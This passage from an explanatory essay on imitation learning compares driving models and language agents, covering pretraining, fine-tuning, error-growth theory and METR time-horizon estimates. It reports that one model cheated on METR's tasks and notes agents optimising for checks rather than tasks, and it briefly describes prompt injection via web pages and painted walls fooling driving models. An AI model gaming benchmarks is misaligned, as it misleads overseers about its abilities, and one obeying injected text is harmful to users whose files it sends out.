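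PlanT 2.0 doesn't have to recognise objects, because the simulator gives it the position of every one. It still completed far fewer of the changed routes, and its combined score fell by 69.5% when lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road. Better recognition of strange objects would not have fixed this. The standard CARLA demonstrations rarely show a car stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road, and the model had learned to associate particular sizes and positions of objects with particular manoeuvres.

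In another test, a wall with a life-size picture of a road on it blocked the way, and every model failed. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. General knowledge of images may have made this mistake more likely, since the picture showed things the model had learned to recognise.

### Robots trained with and without pretraining

The missing comparison has been made for robot arms. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three vision-language models on robot demonstrations, starting each once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. On Simpler-Bridge, a simulated test of handling objects, the pretrained versions scored between about 47 and 55, and the versions without pretraining scored between 14.5 and 18.2. On Calvin, where the robot attempts chains of five tasks in a setting absent from its training data, the pretrained versions completed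 an average of 3.5 to 4.1 tasks per chain, and the others completed 1.1 to 1.8.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) likewise found that random starting weights gave substantially worse results on every benchmark it used. Because only the starting weights differed, these large effects are strong evidence that pretraining contributes something to a cloned policy.

But a network that starts from random weights has to learn to see, understand instructions and move an arm, all from the demonstrations. It may fail because it never learned to identify a cup, which is a more basic problem than meeting a rare situation or relying on a spurious cue. *VLM4VLA* also used the same training settings as for the pretrained models, and a network starting from random weights may need different ones. The experiments therefore support pretraining in general but don't show which of the two claims is right.

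### Why pretrained models still need counterexamples

In 2020, before language agents were common, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues examined the second claim in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one nearly always follows from the other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer".

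Pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues traced the advantage to a small number of such pairs in the training data, which served as counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as the others.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, and in 990 of them the two sentences also share their meaning. A model that judges meaning by word overlap gets the other ten wrong. A model trained from scratch has no better explanation for those ten, so it can reduce its loss by memorising them. A pretrained model already represents who did what to whom, so the same ten examples can lead it to a rule that works on new sentences. Without any counterexamples, the word-overlap rule and the correct rule both fit the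 training data perfectly, so the loss does not favour the correct one.

On this account, pretraining makes counterexamples more useful but can't replace them. In the brake-light example, the first braking image at each stop is a counterexample, and a network that already recognises pedestrians has a good chance of learning from it. The inertia problem may be harder, because when the cause of a restart is out of view, nothing in the image can explain it.

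The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of an agent that submits a patch after any test run. Demonstrations in which a test fails and the expert goes back to editing are counterexamples to that habit. A developer who kept only the shortest, cleanest repairs would discard those demonstrations. This is an inference, since Tu and colleagues tested sentence tasks and not agents.

### How fine-tuning can damage what pretraining supplied

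Fine-tuning may distort even good features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained why in 2022, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their simplest case is a network that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $x$ is the input, $B$ turns it into features, and $v$ is an output layer that combines the features into an answer. Pretraining supplies $B$, but $v$ starts with random values.

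With squared error on training examples $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the gradient that changes the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top$$

Each term contains $x_i^\top$, so training changes the features only along directions that appear in the training inputs. If a new input $x'$ is perpendicular to all of them, every $x_i^\top x'$ is zero, so training leaves its features $Bx'$ unchanged. Meanwhile, training fits the output layer $v$ to the changed features of the training inputs, but the network also applies $v$ to the unchanged features of $x'$.

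Starting $v$ at random makes this worse, because the large early errors change $B$ substantially while $v$ is still poor. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained $v$ first, with $B$ fixed, and then fine-tuned both. Across ten image datasets, ordinary fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than training $v$ alone under familiar conditions, but 7 points less accurate under shifted ones. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point under familiar conditions and 10 points under shifted ones.

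When developers attach a new path-predicting network to a pretrained driving model, gradients from the randomly initialized network can change the pretrained features. Alpamayo-R1 has such a network but blocks its gradients from reaching the vision-language model. Language agents are usually at less risk from a random output layer because their actions are text, so they keep their pretrained output layer. Their features can still change for other reasons.

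Later work on robots supports the general idea. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing vision-language models for robot control. One retrains all the weights, and the other, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. LoRA gave the more reliable starting point, and Lin and colleagues conclude that changing the pretrained features too much can weaken that starting point. In driving, *AutoMoT* (2026) found that fine-tuning its vision-language model on driving data improved planning only marginally, so such fine-tuning may bring little benefit.

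In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models had lost some of their ability to answer questions about a scene. They wrote 7,285 questions about nuScenes recordings, some about objects that influence the car, such as a green light, and others about visible but irrelevant objects, such as a van parked well out of the way. Guessing would score 45.8% overall. The table compares two general models with driving models built on them.

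| Model | All questions | Influential objects | Irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 56.7% | 73.5% |
| OpenREAD, built on it | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| UniDrive-VLA, built on it | 54.9% | 65.9% | 47.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, built on it | 36.9% | 46.4% | 32.7% |

All three driving models were worse than their general counterparts at dismissing irrelevant objects. This is the opposite of what the second claim predicts, since the developers had started with models that could often tell a distraction from a cause. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences between driving models to the rewards used in later training. This ability declined most with rewards that tied the model's reasoning to its path on familiar scenes.

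Some of the decline may have less worrying explanations. Alpamayo-1.5 scored below chance, and the researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong, so it may have partly lost the ability to answer in the required format. A model that became more likely to answer that objects matter could also score higher on influential objects and lower on irrelevant ones, as OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA did.

It is also uncertain whether the answers affect the driving. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with error in the predicted path (−0.1). In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with reasoning that called for different behaviour, and its planned path did not change. One scene is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a fluent explanation shows a model is acting on the right cause.

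### Language agents moved to new rules and tasks

If pretraining protects a cloned policy, a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations should cope with a small change to the rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate city streets. The model learned with compass directions, such as "turn north", and was tested on relative ones, such as "turn left". In both tasks, the prompt stated the rule.

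The researchers continued training the same pretrained model either on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. These are the results for the text-input versions under the new rules.

| Task | Before further training | After more demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

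The fall to 1.3% happened because fine-tuning had trained the model to ignore the part of the prompt that contained the rule. The model did not lack the necessary knowledge, since it could follow the new directions before the extra demonstrations.

The training data made this easy, because when every prompt states the same rule, a model that ignores the rule has the same loss as one that uses it. In Tu and colleagues' terms, there were no counterexamples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, a reply from later in 2025, tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When the instructions varied during training, the fine-tuned models followed new ones well. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped them with harder versions, such as larger Sokoban grids. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

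Supervised fine-tuning can avoid memorisation if the demonstrations vary in the respect that will later change. This condition is hard to meet for a real agent, because the developer would have to anticipate which tools or rules will change.

Tests on more agent-like tasks support the same conclusion. Fu, He and colleagues reported in *AgentRefine* (2025) that models fine-tuned on existing collections of agent demonstrations did well in the environments those collections covered and poorly in new ones. Even in a familiar environment, small changes to the wording of the available actions sharply reduced performance. The models often made formatting errors or repeated one mistake for many turns. Training on varied, artificially generated environments, with examples of an agent correcting itself, improved results on new tasks.

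In *RL's Razor*, published the same year, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed an explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage. They found that the further a model's output probabilities moved from the original model's on the new task, the more of its earlier abilities it tended to lose. Reinforcement learning makes the better answers among those the model already gives more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Training on demonstrations can pull the model towards text it would never have written. The explanation also fits the result from Xie and colleagues, described earlier, in which the student lost more ability on other tasks from cloning a larger expert than from on-policy distillation.

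### Failures that pretraining leaves in place

Pretraining seems most useful when a policy struggles to recognise something or understand an instruction. It does less for a policy that recognises the situation but has learned the wrong response. Alpamayo-R1 failed in this second way before reinforcement learning. At a stop sign, its written reasoning was to slow down, stop and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. This looks like the inertia problem, although nobody altered the car's recorded motion to test whether that was the cause.

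NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good reasoning and for choosing paths that matched its stated reasoning. Agreement between the reasoning and the path rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model completed the stop correctly in the published example. The model already had the knowledge it needed, but imitation had not taught it to act on that knowledge.

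Rowe and colleagues didn't rely on pretraining to prevent copying either. During the first stage of training, they removed the car's past path from the input to discourage their model from using it as a shortcut. In language agents, as noted earlier, copying may even come from pretraining.

Covariate shift also persists after broad pretraining. Lauffer and colleagues measured coding students that were pretrained models, and the students' transcripts still drifted away from the expert's. How much worse the drift would have been without pretraining is unknown. Repeating the measurement on a student without pretraining is impossible, because a language model with random weights can't make use of a bug report.

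To test whether pretraining helps a model recover from mistakes, a developer could save copies of one model after different amounts of pretraining, fine-tune each on the same repair demonstrations, and compare copies that predict new expert turns equally well. If the copies with more pretraining recovered more often after the same planted mistake, the extra pretraining would explain the difference. The developer could test the second claim on the same set of models by repeating the experiment with a misleading cue in the demonstrations, with and without a few counterexamples.

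## Properties of driving that change how errors grow

Whether an agent recovers from a planted mistake depends on the task as well as the model. A programmer can undo a wrong edit in a code file, but a car that has hit something can't restart the manoeuvre. The quadratic bound on cloning doesn't reflect these differences because it rests on worst-case assumptions about every task. Later theoretical results are much better for some tasks and much worse for others.

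### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a student needs as tasks get longer. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $R$ the highest total cost a task can have. The student chooses one policy from a set $\Pi$, and $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much it has to learn. For a student trained to minimise its number of disagreements with the expert, the standard result is

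$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim \frac{R\,T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and the right-hand side grows with $T^2$. A task twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations.

Language-model developers normally use the log loss, which penalises the student by $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each expert action. For a student trained this way, Foster and colleagues prove that

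$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The factor $T$ no longer appears. If a task is scored only as a success or failure, $R = 1$ and the task's length no longer matters. If loss is counted at every step, the total grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to recover from.

The improvement comes from analyzing the whole trajectory. The older analysis bounds the chance that the student ever leaves the expert's path by multiplying the average disagreement per step by $T$. But the log losses for one demonstration add up to the negative log-probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training on $n$ demonstrations therefore limits the chance of leaving the path at any point to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, and leaving it reduces performance by at most $R$.

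The result holds only if the student can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same policy at every step. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ becomes a sum of $T$ terms and the missing factor returns. A language model meets the second condition because it uses the same weights on every turn. It may not meet the first if it has 4 billion parameters and its expert has 30 billion, as in the software experiments by Li and colleagues.

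The expert must also be deterministic, whereas a language model usually samples its text. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert acts partly at random and every step has a penalty, quadratic error growth can be unavoidable, although linear growth is possible if mistakes are recoverable.

They also tested the theory by varying the length of two tasks, a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap between the student and the expert did not grow with task length, after adjusting for the larger rewards available in longer tasks. Simpler tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

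According to the theory, asking the expert for labels can't improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the set of policies. But DAgger clearly helped in the kart game and in software repair. Foster and colleagues accept that such benefits are probably real and suggest that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

### Why steering errors can grow exponentially

A steering angle can take any value in a range, and this changes how errors grow. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems of the form $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the control and the student doesn't know $f$. The systems look safe because they are *exponentially stable*, so the effect of a small disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, up to a constant factor. The expert is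 smooth and deterministic.

Let $\epsilon_n$ be the smallest error that any method could achieve on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. For some of these systems, a smooth, deterministic student that learns only from the demonstrations has an error of at least

$$e^{cT}\,\epsilon_n$$

when it acts for itself, where $c$ is a positive constant. To see how fast this kind of growth is, suppose that a deviation increases by 10% per step. One millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps and about 14 metres after 100.

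A stable system can behave this badly because the student's corrections make it unstable. For example, the demonstrations may be consistent with two cars that respond differently to the steering wheel. The correction that steadies one car makes the other swing further out, and the demonstrations don't show which car the student is driving. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both cars but wouldn't match the demonstrations. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

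A student can match an expert's tokens exactly. If the expert's next command is to run the tests and the student writes the same command, the student reaches the state the expert would have reached. Steering is continuous, so the student almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. If steering at 3.02 degrees when the expert steers at 3.00 counts as a disagreement, the student disagrees at nearly every step, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound $T^2\epsilon$ provides no useful limit.

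The division between tokens and steering isn't strict. The walking robot in the tests by Foster and colleagues had continuous controls, yet longer tasks did it no harm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential growth can happen, not that it always does, and they identify several ways to avoid it:

- **Varied demonstrations.** Plain cloning works if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. ALVINN's shifted images may have helped for a similar reason, although software created them.
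- **Action chunks.** The student commits to several actions at a time before it looks again. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error.
- **Less simple policies.** A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain cloning.

If the system is unstable on its own, action chunks and more complex policies don't help in the worst case. With some sets of demonstrations, exponential error growth is then unavoidable unless the student can interact with the system or the expert. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can still prevent this if the expert's control keeps the system stable.

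Discrete actions prevent tiny differences from slowly building up, but they don't make an agent safe, because one wrong word in a command can delete a folder. A computer-use agent that clicks on screen coordinates has nearly continuous actions, though a click that is off by a few pixels usually still lands on the button.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems by what a developer needs in order to solve them.

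| Regime | Situation | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The student can represent the expert's policy | Enough recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | The student can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state the student reaches | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | The student reaches states that the expert never visits | An expert who can label those states |

The positive results of Foster and colleagues fall in the easy regime, and the kart at the edge of the track is an example of the hard one. For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose remedies that assume an expert could recover from an error in a single step, which they acknowledge is often a very strong requirement.

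Language agents are probably in the hard regime on long tasks, because an expert that finds bugs quickly will almost never produce 29 turns of failed search. The regime is called "hard" because of the kind of data it requires, but that data is often easy to collect for language agents.

### Time, reversibility and second attempts

A car keeps moving while it decides what to do, and at 30 metres per second it covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. A software agent can usually write pages of reasoning before its next command without the files changing in the meantime. This should make each decision more reliable. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models trained to reason stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. An agent bidding in an auction doesn't have this extra time, but a car sometimes does, as when Waymo's car waited behind a school bus and asked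 a remote worker what to do.

Models may also come to rely less on pausing to reason in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to measure it well.

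Being able to undo an action limits the harm one mistake can do, which is the quantity $u$ in DAgger's bound. A wrong edit has a small $u$ if someone notices it and version control can restore the file, while a payment to the wrong account has a large $u$. Driving has both kinds of mistake, since a car can steer back from a slight drift but can't undo a collision.

Tests of agents may underestimate this risk. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI agents, acknowledges that very few of its tasks penalise mistakes heavily.

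An agent in a software environment can also start again with a clean copy and an empty transcript, which removes the accumulated errors. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but real attempts are less independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts might solve only about two-thirds of these tasks. Many live websites also can't be reset, while a simulator lets a student driver repeat the same junction thousands of times.

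### Labels, checks and alternative routes

A human driver can't safely label the moment before a crash, whereas an expert model can label any transcript from a language agent. This difference is smaller in a simulator, where the expert can be a program, and disappears for the most capable language models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

When success can be checked, developers can discard failed demonstrations and reward good attempts, and an agent that can run the check may notice a mistake before it spreads. But an agent can also end up optimizing for the check instead of the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.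 Driving has some clear checks, such as whether the car hit anything, but they don't cover everything that makes a good driver.

Many agent tasks can be completed in several ways, so leaving the expert's path is not necessarily an error, as web agents' low offline scores showed. In driving, a simple policy can fail when there are several valid routes. If half of the demonstrations pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimises squared error may average them and drive into the branch. A language model can avoid this by sampling one plan, but it could still fail by switching to another plan partway through. Some agent tasks also have only one acceptable result, such as a transfer to a particular account.

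### Other people in the environment

Other road users react to a car's mistakes. If a car pulls out too slowly, the driver behind may brake, which prevents a crash, or overtake, which creates a new hazard. A compiler, by contrast, responds the same way however long a language agent hesitates. An agent that negotiates with a customer, or edits code that colleagues are also changing, is in a situation more like driving in traffic. METR's tasks involve no other agents, so its time horizons don't measure the effect of others' reactions.

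Agents also read text that strangers wrote. A web page may contain an instruction to send the user's files somewhere, and an agent may follow it as if the user had asked. An average error rate is less informative here, because an attacker can search for the rare input on which the policy fails and present it repeatedly. Demonstrations from ordinary websites are unlikely to show an expert ignoring such an instruction.

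Driving models, like language agents, can be attacked deliberately. A wall with a picture of a road on it fooled every model in *Fail2Drive*, and someone could paint one on purpose. By contrast, a coding agent that reads only trusted files has little exposure to hostile text.

### A constant failure rate

The best version of NVIDIA's steering network averaged about 500 km on highways between takeovers. If the risk is the same on every kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without a takeover is $e^{-d/500}$, or about 82% for 100 km. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to language agents, with the time a person needs in place of distance. If $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

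$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula also fixes the 80% horizon, $h_{80}$:

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

An agent would behave this way if a task were a chain of subtasks, each equally risky per minute of human work, and failing any one meant failing the whole task. The formula fitted METR's data reasonably well, and Ord took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was close enough to 0.322 given the noise.

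Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures as an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and the model would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%.

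One possible reason is measurement error. METR's 95% interval for the longer horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Dividing the shorter horizon, 27 minutes, by the lower limit gives about 0.25, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although both horizons come from one fitted curve and would not vary independently. The original suite also had few tasks of the relevant length. *how to game the metr plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours.

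Even a perfectly measured ratio of 0.09 would not show that the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose that 40% of tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% have a half-life of 18 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, but the average success rates are

$$0.4 \times 2^{-27/30} + 0.6 \times 2^{-27/1080} \approx 0.80$$

$$0.4 \times 2^{-289/30} + 0.6 \times 2^{-289/1080} \approx 0.50$$

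These match the figures for Opus 4.5. Short tasks have a lower average success rate than the simple formula predicts because some of them are hard. The average falls slowly on longer tasks because the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks do differ in this way. METR launches six runs of each task. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, but GPT-5's runs either all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of tasks near its 50% horizon.

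### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Ord later dropped the constant rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded in February 2026 that the risk of failure falls during a task, though he was puzzled that Opus 4.5 did not have a more human-like $k$.

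The same problem of unequal tasks affects this conclusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves METR fits can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Tasks of varying difficulty can produce METR's curve, $1/(1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta})$, with any within-task $k$ from $\beta$ upwards. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58, so the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

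In Zhao's model, two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed with probability $S(2^{1/k}t)$, the same as one run of a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the rate rises within a task, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. On the original suite, the estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models, including Opus 4.5. On the revised suite, they pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. According to the preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation and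 drafting, and Zhao checked the proofs and results.

A rising rate would fit compounding errors, but it could also mean that a task twice as long for a person is more than twice as hard for a model. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people, so human time is also not a count of the agent's decisions. Zhao suggests testing agents on the first part of a task, then on longer versions of the same task, with repeated runs of each.

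Language agents may already have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

### METR's newer figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite with 228 tasks, up from 170. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the statistical model lowered recent 50% horizons and often raised 80% horizons. Both effects would bring the ratio closer to 0.322.

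Newer models are harder to measure because they solve most of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was 12 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts the Mythos model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would then be 0.25 or less, but the 50% figure is too uncertain to test the constant-rate model.

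Time horizons depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. Naam uses company data on real research work to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. METR has also estimated time horizons for self-driving, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that much of the data outside its main software tests is less robust.
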